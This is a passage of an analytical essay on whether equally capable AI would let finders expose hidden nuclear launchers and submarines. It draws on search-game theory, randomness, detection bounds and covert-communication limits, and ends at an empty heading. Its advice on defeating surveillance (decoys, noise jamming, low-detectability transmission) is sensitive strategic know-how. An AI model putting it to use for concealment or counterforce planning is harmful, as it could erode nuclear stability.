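If a system has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because the defender probably repaired a different one. If each finds five, the attacker expects 2.5. If each finds nine, the attacker expects 0.9 again, and once the defender has found all ten, there are none left to exploit. The attacker gains at first because the defender misses many of the flaws the attacker finds, and loses later as the defender finds nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

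Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, and illustrate it with the Normandy landings. Allied deception worked partly because it forced the Germans to spread their troops over many plausible landing sites. They argue that if both sides had had far more troops, the Germans could have guarded all the plausible sites more easily, and deception would have been worth less even though the Germans were no better at seeing through it.

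Garfinkel and Dafoe do not apply the model to hidden missiles, so this application is an inference from their work. The finder takes the defender's role because it tries to cover everything, even though it would be the one attacking in a nuclear war. The hider takes the attacker's role because it benefits from gaps in the search. Suppose a launcher could hide in any of ten valleys. At capability *a*, the hider puts *a* launchers in different valleys at random and the finder watches *a* valleys.

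| Capability of both sides | Chance of finding a given launcher | Launchers expected to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

P(a, a), the chance of finding any one launcher, rises from the start, but the number of launchers that stay hidden also rises until the finder watches half the valleys, and then falls. A country could therefore feel safer for years because more of its launchers stayed hidden, even as the finder moved steadily toward watching every valley.

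The result depends on the number of hiding places staying at ten, just as the original model assumes that no new flaws appear. The chance of finding a launcher is the number of places watched divided by the number available, so saturation favours the finder only if the number watched grows proportionally faster than the number available. If AI lets the finder watch ten places instead of five, but the hider digs enough tunnels to raise the total from ten to twenty, the chance stays at 50 percent. If the hider raises the total to forty, the chance drops to 25 percent.

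Submarine hunters have some hope of eventually covering the oceans because the area is fixed, though they have tens of millions of square miles to watch. On land, the hider can add places to search by building tunnels, sheds and road shelters, and each decoy gives the finder another object to check. It is uncertain which side can add more per dollar, and greater intelligence could make both the finder's drones and the hider's tunnels cheaper.

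The finder must also recognise what is in the places it watches. Garfinkel and Dafoe list several conditions that are together enough to produce their pattern, and one is that an attack achieves almost nothing wherever the defender has full coverage. They doubt that missile defense can meet this condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and might get in one another's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping one missile, then on average two missiles out of ten get past ten interceptors, and twenty out of a hundred get past a hundred. Similarly, if good camouflage fooled the finder one time in five, watching every valley in a country with 100 launchers would still leave about 20 hidden. Geist's argument about deception therefore still applies to a finder that can see everywhere.

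Garfinkel and Dafoe note another factor that could help finders, which is that a defender benefits if both sides' tools tend to discover the same software flaws, because it then repairs more of the flaws the attacker has found. Two equally capable AIs with similar training might likewise pick the same hiding places, which gives the hider another reason to choose at random.

### The reply from physics and countermeasures

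Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that AI will improve searches, but doubt that it will improve them enough. Winter-Levy argues that watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater vehicles, most of which have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. Complete coverage would also require placing sensors in waters that the rival patrols, where it could sabotage them. No improvement in software would remove the physical limits on a submarine's signature.

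The countermeasures they describe are often simple. A country can hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster, and in a war it could destroy satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. Winter-Levy stresses that many such measures do not require technology as advanced as the finder's. If he is right, a country could keep its launchers hidden even from a finder with better AI, not just from one with equal AI.

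Even a correct location soon goes out of date. Horowitz notes that a launcher may move while the finder passes its location to a weapon and the weapon travels there. At 60 kilometers an hour, a launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometers of its last known position after half an hour. If it could drive in any direction, that is an area of about 2,800 square kilometers, compared with about 310 after ten minutes. Attackers can therefore gain a lot from weapons that arrive sooner. Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes. Sending new coordinates to a missile in flight would also help, but Press explains that American nuclear weapons generally do not accept outside signals, partly because an enemy could use the link to corrupt them.

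Press thinks sceptics make hiding look too easy by judging each new sensor on its own and dwelling on the faults of its first version. Real searches combine several methods. In the Cold War, the United States learned how Soviet submarines operated, then placed groups of sensors where the submarines were likely to pass, and practiced following them on real patrols. Such practice is a good answer to part of Winter-Levy's objection that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike. In peacetime, a navy can test whether it can follow a submarine and learn how often it loses contact. But it cannot test whether it could destroy all of an enemy's submarines at once, and it may not learn which tricks the other side is saving for a war.

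Pimpale argues that an attacker could avoid part of the search by striking without warning. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, he writes, so a surprise attacker would need to find only the few submarines at sea. This works only while the launchers stay in garrison, and a country that feared such an attack could send them out more often. Pimpale also expects the attacker to overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender can invent the next, but only because the attacker has better AI. He concedes that protecting the ability to retaliate tends to be easier than defending against retaliation.

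Lalwani and Winter-Levy are least confident about a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Winter-Levy says there could be a dangerous period if AI produced military advantages faster than threatened states could adapt. But he expects bureaucracy, testing and fear of error to slow the attacker too, which would give the hider some time. Lalwani adds that a state could not be certain it had found every weapon unless it was also certain it had seen through every countermeasure.

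Experts in 2025 and 2026 remain divided. Winter-Levy cites Stefanick's view that missile submarines will probably remain reliable for the next twenty years and beyond, while Pimpale thinks a state with a large lead could threaten them by the mid-2030s. Horowitz, writing in 2026, says it is unclear whether AI surveillance will undermine retaliatory forces on land or at sea. Press is confident that the trend favors finders, but he still believes a country can build an arsenal that would survive an attack. He advises against relying on submarines alone and recommends a mix of mobile and hardened weapons, which would force an attacker to solve several problems at once.

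## The view that equal intelligence cancels out

Two careful players will draw every game of tic-tac-toe, and so would two superintelligent computers. Once both sides know the best moves, more intelligence doesn't help either of them. If hiding and finding work the same way, P(a, a) may change while both sides are still learning to play well, but it will then stay at one level however much smarter they become.

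Game theory proves that equal intelligence cancels out in contests whose rules stay fixed. An arms race is harder to analyze because AI could improve submarines and sensors as well as the decisions about how to use them, and a better sensor changes the rules. The view therefore depends on two claims. The first is that equal skill in using existing equipment cancels out, which is close to certain if both sides have a good source of randomness. The second is that inventions also cancel out, and the evidence for that is mostly historical analogy.

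### Why a fixed game has a fixed value

A contest is zero-sum if whatever one side gains, the other loses. Hiding a missile launcher is zero-sum if the hider cares only about lowering the chance of discovery and the finder only about raising it. Suppose the launcher is in one of seven shelters and the finder has time to search only one. An equally capable AI could predict a reasoned choice, so the hider does best with a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with set probabilities. If the hider gives each shelter a probability of one in seven, even a smarter finder has a one in seven chance of success wherever it looks, and the launcher survives about 86 percent of the time.

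By opening a shelter at random, the finder can guarantee a one-in-seven chance of finding the launcher, wherever the hider has put it. Since the hider can keep the chance from rising above one in seven, that number is the value of the game, meaning the average result when both sides play as well as possible. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game between two players with finitely many options has a value.

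In this game, P(a, a) is one in seven whenever both sides are capable enough to play well, which requires only drawing lots. At lower capabilities, it can be higher or lower. If a hider uses a favorite shelter 40 percent of the time, a finder who has noticed the habit and looks there will find the launcher 40 percent of the time, but one who keeps looking in the other six shelters will find it only 10 percent of the time.

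Real hiding places are not equally good. Hohzaki (2016), in *Search Games*, a survey of the field, gives the value for this case. If αₖ is the chance that a look at place k reveals a launcher that is there, then

value = 1 / (1/α₁ + 1/α₂ + … + 1/αₙ).

Suppose four of the seven places are in woods, where a look succeeds half the time, and three are in the open, where it always succeeds. The value is 1/(4 × 2 + 3 × 1), or one in eleven. The best hider uses each wooded place with probability 2/11 and each open place with probability 1/11, so it parks in the open about a quarter of the time. Always using the woods would be worse, because the finder could ignore the open ground and succeed one time in eight. But if the finder gets a sensor that sees through trees, every α becomes 1 and the value rises to one in seven, even though neither side has become better or worse at choosing.

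The same reasoning applies to contests with several rounds. Hohzaki describes one that Melvin Dresher proposed in 1962 for studying inspections under arms reduction treaties. A state can break the treaty at most once during a number of periods, and the inspector has a limited number of visits. The inspector gains a point for catching a violation, loses a point for missing one, and scores nothing if the state complies throughout. With two periods and one visit, the inspector scores minus one third on average when both sides play optimally. In the first period, the inspector should visit with probability one third, and the state should cheat with the same probability. If the state complies in the first period, it should cheat in the second only if the inspector has used up the visit. On average, the state gets away with cheating four times in nine, is caught once in nine, and complies throughout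 in the other four. Better reasoning would not help the inspector, but a second visit would raise the average score to zero.

### The princess and the monster

A submarine can be anywhere in a large area, and searching for it takes time. The mathematician Rufus Isaacs described a simplified version of this problem in 1965. *On Search Games That Include Ambush* (Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues, 2013) quotes his description in full. A monster hunts a princess in a completely dark room whose boundary they both know. The monster, "supposed highly intelligent", moves at a known speed, while the princess can move as she likes. He catches her when he comes within a certain distance, small compared with the room. He wants to catch her as soon as possible, and she wants to delay capture.

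Shmuel Gal solved the game in the late 1970s. If the room has area A, the monster can detect the princess at distance r, and he moves at speed v, the expected time to capture is about

A / (2 × r × v).

Hohzaki states that as the detection radius r shrinks, 2r times the value of the game approaches the area. This assumes a speed of 1, so dividing the value by the actual speed v gives the time in hours. The monster sweeps a strip 2r wide, so he covers 2rv of new ground each hour. As Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues put it, the value equals the time he would need to search the space exhaustively.

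A searcher that moves at 50 kilometers an hour and detects its target within 5 kilometers covers 500 square kilometers an hour. In a region of 1,000,000 square kilometers, about the size of Egypt, the expected time to find the target is 2,000 hours, or about 83 days.

Both players can guarantee this result. In Gal's solution the monster divides the room into many narrow rectangles, picks one at random, searches it for a while and then picks another. The princess goes to a random place, waits, and then moves to another place unrelated to the last, so she may end up on ground the monster has already searched. According to Gal's review in *Search Theory* (Alpern, Fokkink and colleagues, 2013), a hider who picks a random place and never moves lasts only half as long, or 1,000 hours here.

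The formula depends only on the area, the detection radius and the speed. Isaacs already assumed a very intelligent monster, and a more intelligent one would not change the answer of 2,000 hours. Doubling the detection radius to 10 kilometers would cut the answer to 1,000 hours, and a quieter target that halved the radius would raise the answer to 4,000.

Setting a deadline also allows the result to be expressed as P(a, a). The searcher has about a 0.05 percent chance of finding the target in any given hour, or about 30 percent over a 30-day search. That chance would be the same for two capable human navies and for two superintelligent ones with the same ships and sonar.

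Contests with many hiders and finders can have a similar solution. In *Hide and Seek from a Fixed Base*, Washburn considers forces that can spread over an area in any way, where a hider's chance of escape falls as the search effort around it increases. Both sides should spread out evenly, and the chance of escape then depends only on the total search effort divided by the area.

Intelligence still matters until both sides have found the best strategies, which can be surprisingly hard. Consider three roads of equal length between two towns, with someone hiding at a fixed point on one of them. A searcher who starts in one town should first drive to the other along a random road. Gal's review explains that the searcher should then go a random distance along a second road, turn back, search the third road completely and only then finish the second. This is better than the more obvious plan of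 searching the second road from end to end. Donald Newman suggested the better strategy in the late 1970s, and mathematicians needed about 15 years to prove it optimal.

Nobody has fully solved the princess and monster game even in a straight corridor, but perfect play there is known to improve only slightly on a simple search. If the corridor takes 2 hours to walk, a monster who starts at a random end and walks to the other catches the princess within 1.5 hours on average, however she moves. Hohzaki reports a proof that the average when both sides play optimally is between 15/11 and 13/9 hours, or about 1.36 and 1.44. Perfect play would therefore shorten the monster's search by between 4 and 9 percent. Real searches are more complicated, so superintelligent planners might find larger improvements in them. Those improvements would end once both sides were playing optimally, provided that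 the rules had not changed by then.

### Running short of randomness

A mixed strategy protects a hider only if the finder cannot predict its random choices. Budinich and Fortnow (2018), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, worked out how much protection a player loses when it has too little randomness. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point if the coins match, and the other wins a point if they differ. A hider plays the same game if it moves a launcher each night to a northern or southern valley and the finder can search only one. The hider should choose by flipping a fair coin every night, which takes one random bit per flip.

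Suppose the game lasts n nights and the hider has fewer than (1 − γ)n random bits, where γ is the missing share. Budinich and Fortnow proved that a finder with unlimited computing power can then win at least γ points a night on average. Over 1,000 nights, a finder facing a hider with 900 random bits would pick the right valley about 55 percent of the time instead of 50. With 500 bits the figure would be 75 percent, and with none it would be 100. The finder cannot be sure of more than this, because a hider who flips coins until the bits run out and then follows a fixed pattern loses at most γ points a night.

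The finder's method works like this:

1. It lists every schedule that the hider's random bits could produce.
2. Each night it searches the valley that most of the remaining schedules point to.
3. In the morning it crosses out the schedules that turned out to be wrong.

With two random bits for four nights, the hider can choose among only four schedules, for example NNSN, NSSS, SNNS and SSNN. The finder has an even chance of guessing right on the first night. The result rules out two schedules, and the finder has an even chance again on the second night. After that only one schedule remains, so the finder is certain about the last two nights. On average it is right on three nights out of four, for a total gain of two points, which equals the number of random bits the hider lacked.

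Random bits are easy to generate, however. If 1,000 launchers each moved every hour to one of 1,024 places, each move would use 10 bits, for a total of about 88 million bits (11 megabytes) a year. A device that measures electronic noise or radioactive decay can supply that much. If a state chooses its hiding places with such a device and keeps the results secret, no computer can predict them. A state is at greater risk if it uses software to stretch a small amount of randomness into a long schedule, or lets planners choose places that merely seem random to them.

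### Functions that are hard to reverse

A hider with 500 random bits has about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ possible schedules, far more than any computer could check. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also studied players whose computing time can grow no faster than some fixed power of n. They proved that such players can manage with very few random bits if and only if one-way functions exist.

A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A computer can quickly calculate f(x) from any input x. But if someone picks x at random and reveals only f(x), no efficient program can find an input that gives that result, except with a probability that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows. Multiplying two large primes has long been the textbook candidate, because recovering the primes from their product is much harder than multiplying them.

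If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which are programs that turn a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. No efficient finder can predict such a sequence better than chance, because the prediction would itself serve as a test. For n moves, the seed can be as short as n raised to any fixed power above zero, once n is large enough. At the power of one half, for example, a million moves would need about a thousand random bits. If one-way functions do not exist, an efficient program can always find some predictable pattern in a sequence grown from a short seed.

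Equal growth in ordinary computing power does not threaten a good generator. Each bit the hider adds doubles the work for a finder who has to try every seed, so the hider can cancel a millionfold increase in the finder's speed by adding 20 bits. Budinich and Fortnow also show that, under stronger assumptions, a player with more computing time than its opponent can use even fewer bits, but two equal rivals cannot both have that advantage.

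A mathematical discovery is more dangerous to the hider than a faster computer, because it could give the finder a shortcut. Even if one-way functions exist, the particular function a hider relies on may not be one of them. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could efficiently recover two primes from their product. Cryptographers have since built codes from lattices, which are regular grids of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers, but nobody has proved that they are.

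Mathematics can also make such assumptions safer. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that an efficient way to solve random cases of one lattice problem would also solve every case of certain others, including the hardest. A code built on random cases is therefore secure as long as the hardest cases of those other problems are hard to solve.

An AI capable of original mathematics could find an attack on a system, which would help the finder, or prove the system secure, which would help the hider. A finder that discovered an attack could keep it secret, and the hider would continue using a schedule it wrongly believed to be unpredictable. An equally capable hider might find the same attack first, but this isn't guaranteed. It is safer to choose the places with physical randomness, which no mathematical discovery can make predictable. The hider still has to tell its crews where to go, and it needs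 secure codes to do that by radio. It could instead hand out sealed random schedules in advance, but it would have to keep those from spies.

### Recognizing an opponent's pattern

A finder that searches at random will get the value of the game but never more, even against a careless hider. To do better, it has to notice that the hider is predictable. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) show in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that noticing this can be arbitrarily hard, although playing randomly is easy.

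Pavlovic and colleagues begin with an opponent who plays 0 and 1 alternately for 40 moves. A fair coin would produce that sequence about once in a trillion tries, but any other particular sequence of 40 moves is equally rare. The alternating sequence looks suspicious because it has a short description ("01, twenty times"), while most sequences can only be written out in full. They turn this into a test. If a finder fixes a method of description in advance, fewer than one random sequence in 512 will have a description at least 10 bits shorter than itself. A finder who discovers such a description can be fairly confident that the hider is following a rule.

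Simple statistics will miss many rules. A hider could write the whole numbers one after another in binary (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) and use the digits as its moves. In the long run, every block of digits appears as often as it would in random play, but anyone who guesses the rule can predict every move. The hider could also choose at random on even nights and alternate on odd ones, and only a finder who looked at the odd nights separately would see the pattern.

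In principle, the finder could detect all of these with a single test, by running every possible program a few steps at a time and looking for one that is shorter than the record of the hider's moves but reproduces it. This would eventually expose any regularity that a computer can generate, but Pavlovic and colleagues acknowledge that it soon requires more computation than is feasible. Practical finders can test only a limited range of patterns, and players with more computing power recognize more of them.

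A schedule that looks random to today's analysts could therefore be predictable to a superintelligent finder. This would raise P(a, a) if hiders kept their old habits as both sides improved. But an equally intelligent hider could search its own past movements for patterns and drop any habit it found. Better still, it could replace the habit with physical randomness, which would make the finder's improvement useless.

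### Language models at hide-and-seek

A capable AI may still make predictable choices. West and Potts (2025) tested this in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, using versions of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. A base model has learned only to continue text, and an aligned model has had further training to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

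In each round of hide-and-seek, the researchers told the model the hiding places and what had happened so far, then asked it to choose where to hide. The seeker was a simple program that could read the model's probabilities for its next answer and always searched the most likely place. The ideal score is for seven hiding places. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which the model escaped. The Tulu versions come from a separate set of training methods. SFT uses example answers, DPO uses comparisons between answers, and Full adds reinforcement learning to both.

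| Hider | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random choice | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Base model | 66.9 | 75.5 |
| Llama-Instruct | 43.5 | 31.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | 40.9 | 53.1 |
| Tulu-DPO | 25.0 | 34.9 |
| Tulu-Full | 22.4 | 33.2 |

Both base models escaped more often than any aligned model of the same size, but still less often than a hider choosing at random. The larger version of Meta's own aligned model escaped less often than the smaller one, although the other four improved with size. West and Potts suggest that alignment pushes models toward single correct answers, which is a disadvantage when a task requires varied answers. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models chose 7 far too often. In rock-paper-scissors, they were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

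The experiment favored the finder. A real finder could seldom read the hider's probabilities and would have to infer them from past moves. The models also had no random-number tool. If a program had drawn the hiding place for them, even the worst model would have escaped 86 percent of the time. The models are also much weaker than those of late 2026. So the results are weak evidence of how well a superintelligent planner could hide if it used physical randomness. They do suggest that a state should not let an AI pick the final hiding place by its own judgment, and that making the AI more capable may not fix the problem.

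### Whether the rules stay fixed

The argument so far assumes that areas, sensors and hiding places stay the same. The broader claim is that changes in technology also tend to cancel out. *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) makes a historical case for something close to this. Tabarrok notes that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor defenders have gained a decisive advantage. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war has varied greatly from year to year since 1400, but he sees almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and airstrikes. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

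This is plausible because a state with much to lose will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the loss, so a new threat usually leads to new spending on protection. Tabarrok proposes another reason, which he calls underdeveloped: attackers also have to defend themselves. An invading army must hold the territory it takes, and hackers need good security of their own. A technology that favors attack or defense may therefore leave the balance of power between two rivals unchanged.

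This second reason is less reassuring for nuclear forces, because the balance between hiding and finding can change greatly while the balance of power stays equal. Suppose two rivals with the same AI each hide their own missiles and search for the other's. If a new sensor exposed both arsenals equally, neither state would gain power over the other, but P(a, a) would rise for both. Each would then have more reason to fire first, before it lost its missiles.

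War deaths are also a poor measure of either balance. In his reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, O'Keefe (2024) points out that the balance between attack and defense is usually specific to two states and a territory. Strong defenses might make wars rarer but also longer and bloodier, as in the First World War, so a steady death rate could hide large changes in the balance. Cannon, for example, made many castle walls far less useful. He suggests looking at territory instead. Four states now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he is confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. This suggests that the stronger side has often been able to win outright.

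Whether equal superintelligence would cancel out depends on whether it would mainly improve play or mainly change the rules. In the princess and monster game, inventions cancel out only if they leave the expected search time, A/(2rv), unchanged. If a finder's new sonar tripled the detection radius and the hider's quieter hull halved it, the radius would go from 5 to 7.5 kilometers and the expected search would shorten from 2,000 hours to about 1,330. If the sonar instead doubled the radius and the hull cut it to a third, the search would lengthen to 3,000 hours. Game theory gives a value for each set of rules but no reason to expect the two inventions to be equally effective. Even equal growth in existing capabilities need not cancel out, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model showed.

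Tabarrok could answer that a side that falls behind will work harder to catch up, and that this has happened many times before. That is a fair reason to expect large changes to reverse eventually. O'Keefe's most important objection is that a temporary advantage may be enough. He was writing about a conflict between humanity and a hostile AI, but the point also applies to a disarming strike, which would take hours or days. If finders tripled their detection radius and hiders took two years to restore the old radius, the expected search would take about 670 hours throughout those two years. A state could lose its missiles in that time, even though the long-run average might look stable.

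## Whether repeated observation exposes anything that is hidden

In the search games above, the monster catches the princess as soon as he comes within a set distance of her. Real sensors are less definite. An underwater microphone near a quiet submarine records the noise of the sea plus a very faint sound from the submarine, and the finder has to judge from the recording whether a submarine is there. One recording may be almost useless, but a finder can make thousands. If the slight evidence in each recording always adds up, a patient finder would eventually expose anything that leaves a trace, and a more intelligent hider could only delay being found.

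### The best possible test

Suppose a microphone labels each minute quiet, medium or loud, with these chances:

| | Quiet | Medium | Loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| No submarine | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Submarine nearby | 40% | 30% | 30% |

The total variation distance (TV) between two probability distributions measures how far they differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, one from each column, which here is (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1.

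A finder that raises the alarm after every loud minute will miss 70 percent of submarines and give a false alarm in 20 percent of empty minutes. The two error rates add up to 0.9, which is 1 − TV. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) starts from a standard theorem that the two error rates of any test add up to at least 1 − TV. A finder reaches this minimum by always choosing the explanation that makes the reading more likely. It can miss fewer submarines by accepting more false alarms, but it cannot bring the total below 0.9.

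Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the same limit into a bound on the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a random real case above a random empty one:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The bound follows because a detector's catch rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV, and the AUROC is the average catch rate over all possible false-alarm rates.

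| TV | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 (guessing) |
| 0.1 | 0.595 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.995 |

Practical uses often need a very large total variation distance (TV). To catch 90 percent of real cases with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a finder needs a TV of at least 0.89.

More processing cannot raise these limits. A finder might filter the recording, combine it with others or feed it to a neural network, but each step is part of a test, and the theorem covers every test. Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality. Schnell (2026) writes in *Who Wrote This?* that if the same observation can arise in both situations, even a perfect classifier will sometimes be wrong about it.

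A more intelligent finder with the same data can therefore get closer to the limit but cannot pass it. In the microphone example, the simplest rule already reaches the limit, so superintelligence would not help the finder. Real detectors usually fall short of the limit, partly because nobody knows the two distributions exactly, so a more intelligent finder could do better. The hider can use its intelligence to lower the limit by making the two rows of the table more alike.

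The finder's best response is to collect different data. Schnell contrasts a detector that reads a finished essay with the interrogator in Alan Turing's imitation game, who can choose each question after hearing the last answer. Well-chosen questions make a person and a machine respond more differently, which raises the total variation distance (TV) between their responses. A navy does something similar when it sends out a sonar pulse instead of only listening, or moves a drone closer to an odd reading. Intelligence helps the finder work out which new observation would reveal the most.

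### Many weak readings

Chakraborty and colleagues objected that the bound on a single sample is too pessimistic, because someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can usually read many of its posts. They showed that if the samples are independent and the TV for one sample is above zero, however slightly, the TV for the collection approaches 1 as more samples are added. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the value for one sample.

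Suppose a sensor's readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and a submarine raises the average reading by 0.1. Averaging n independent readings divides the standard deviation by √n, because random errors partly cancel. With 900 readings, the standard deviation of the average is 1/30, and the submarine's effect is three times as large.

| Independent readings | Effect divided by noise | AUROC | Submarines caught at 1% false alarms |
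|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 400 | 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 900 | 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 1,600 | 4 | 0.998 | 95% |

Even with an AUROC of 0.98, the finder would miss a quarter of the submarines at a 1 percent false alarm rate. If it had to check 100,000 places with only about one false alarm in total, it would need about 3,500 readings of each place to catch 95 percent of the submarines.

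The required number of readings grows with the inverse square of the signature's strength. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) derives the same rule for programs that detect AI-written text. This favors the hider, because if it makes its signature ten times weaker, the finder needs a hundred times as many readings. If AI instead gave the finder a hundred times as many readings and made the signature only five times weaker, the signal-to-noise ratio of the combined readings would double. P(a, a) holds patrols and search time fixed, so a smarter finder can gain readings only by using recordings it previously ignored or by scheduling its sensors better.

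The results of Sadasivan and Chakraborty do not contradict each other. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that Sadasivan's result concerns a known pair of distributions, while Chakraborty's requires independent samples. Schnell adds that a longer text never makes the best possible test worse, but may not reduce its error to zero. The error approaches zero only if later parts of the text keep supplying new evidence, which a hider can try to prevent.

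### The square-root law

Some hiders can choose how strong a signature to leave. A submarine that sends a radio message, for example, can transmit at lower power or send less. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, worked out how much such a sender can safely transmit while an observer listens for any sign of a message. The sender and receiver share a secret codebook, and random noise affects both the receiver and the observer. If the sender has n chances to transmit a symbol, it can safely send on the order of √n bits in total.

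The main steps of the proof are:

1. The observer's two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV, so the sender must keep the TV for the whole record below some small number ε.
2. The TV of a long record is hard to calculate. The proof bounds it by √(nD/2), where D is the relative entropy for one reading, another measure of how far two distributions differ.
3. If the signal has power P and the observer's noise has power σ², then D is about P²/(4σ⁴) for a weak signal. The TV is therefore at most about (P/2σ²) × √(n/2).
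4. To keep this below ε as n grows, the sender must reduce P in proportion to 1/√n.
5. The number of bits that a weak signal carries per symbol is proportional to its power. The total is therefore proportional to n × 1/√n, or √n.

Suppose the receiver and the observer have equal noise, and the sender keeps the total variation distance between the observer's signal distributions with and without a transmission below 0.1. The sender can then transmit roughly 200 bits in a million symbols, and only ten times as many in a hundred million. If the number of bits grows faster than the square root of the number of symbols, then in the long run either the observer will almost certainly detect the transmission or the receiver will be unable to read it.

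A submarine's engine noise also gives away information, but the crew cannot turn it down at will. If the noise sounds like random hiss, its power must halve each time the finder quadruples the number of readings for the submarine to stay hidden. A steady hum that the finder knows in advance is harder to hide, because its power would have to fall to a quarter for the same increase in readings.

The safe total still grows as √n against a much better-informed observer, according to *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026). This observer has everything it could physically obtain, including the timing, the protocol and measurements of the radio channel, but not the secret key. The observer subtracts its best estimate of all the ordinary traffic and looks for a hidden signal in what remains. The safe total is also proportional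 to the power of the remaining noise, which combines noise in the observer's receiver with errors in the subtraction.

If those two parts were equally strong, an observer that learned to subtract perfectly would halve the amount the sender could safely transmit, but could not reduce it further without a better receiver. This shows what intelligence can do for a finder with fixed equipment. The result assumes that the observer knows exactly how strong the remaining noise is.

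### How a hider stops the evidence from adding up

Averaging repeated readings exposes a hidden object only if the readings concern the same object, their errors are independent, and the object's signature differs from the background. A hider can try to undermine each condition.

A hider that moves makes the finder's older readings less useful. Suppose the submarine from the earlier example stays in each place for only 100 readings and then goes to one of three new places. After nine stops, the finder has 900 readings of it but does not know which ones they are, because there are 6,561 possible routes. If the finder adds up the readings along each route and wants only a 1 percent chance of any false alarm, it must set a much stricter threshold for each route. Its chance of recognizing the right route falls from 75 percent to about 5 percent. Waiting for nine more stops lowers the chance to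 below 2 percent, because the evidence doubles but the number of routes is multiplied by almost 20,000.

This protection depends on moving often enough. If the submarine stayed for 400 readings at each stop, the finder would recognize its route about 91 percent of the time after nine stops. The hider's choices must also be unpredictable, and it can use the physical randomness described earlier to make them. A sender can also benefit from unpredictable timing. Ahmadi and colleagues cite a result that a sender who secretly picks one of T time slots can transmit on the order of √(n log T) bits instead of √n, up to a limit proportional to n.

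Averaging does not remove an error that all the readings share. Suppose the finder's estimate of the sea's background noise level is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation one tenth that of the ordinary noise. After 900 readings the AUROC is then 0.75 instead of 0.98, and more readings cannot raise it above 0.76. A hider could create this kind of error on purpose, for example by running noisemakers across the whole area at a volume that changes randomly each day. The finder could respond by subtracting the noise recorded by a second microphone, placed far from any likely hiding place. To counter that, the hider would have to make the noise vary from place to place.

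Weaker dependence between errors only means that the finder needs more observations. Janga and Zhan simulated a text detector in which each word's error had a correlation of 0.3 with the previous word's error. The detector needed about 300 words to catch 80 percent of AI texts with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Their formula gives about 160 words when the errors are independent.

Doubling the standard deviation of the noise also quadruples the number of readings the finder needs. A submarine can get some of this extra noise by staying near busy shipping lanes. Ahmadi and colleagues review work in which a friendly jammer, or real uncertainty about the noise level, lets a sender transmit covertly at a steady rate, which the square-root law otherwise rules out. But a jammer may show the finder where to look, and a finder that learns the noise level regains much of its ability to detect the sender.

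The most complete way to hide is to make the signature identical to the background, because no number of readings can reveal a difference that does not exist. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, show exactly when a sender can do this. In one example, the receiver gets random pluses and minuses in equal numbers when the transmitter is off. A sender who uses pluses and minuses equally often produces the same output, so the total variation distance between "on" and "off" is zero and the sender can transmit at the channel's full normal rate. If no mixture of signals reproduces the "off" state exactly, the square-root law applies again.

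A hider can also change the background to match the signature. Wang and colleagues mention a scheme in which a transmitter sends random symbols whenever it has no message, so that an observer always hears the same thing. Decoys that run all the time do the same for missile launchers. The finder then has to distinguish real launchers from false ones rather than from empty ground, and repeated observation helps only if the decoys are imperfect. Even a tiny flaw may be enough, because if decoys stay in place for months and their heat differs slightly from a real launcher's, the finder can measure the difference as often as it likes.

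### What a physical object cannot remove

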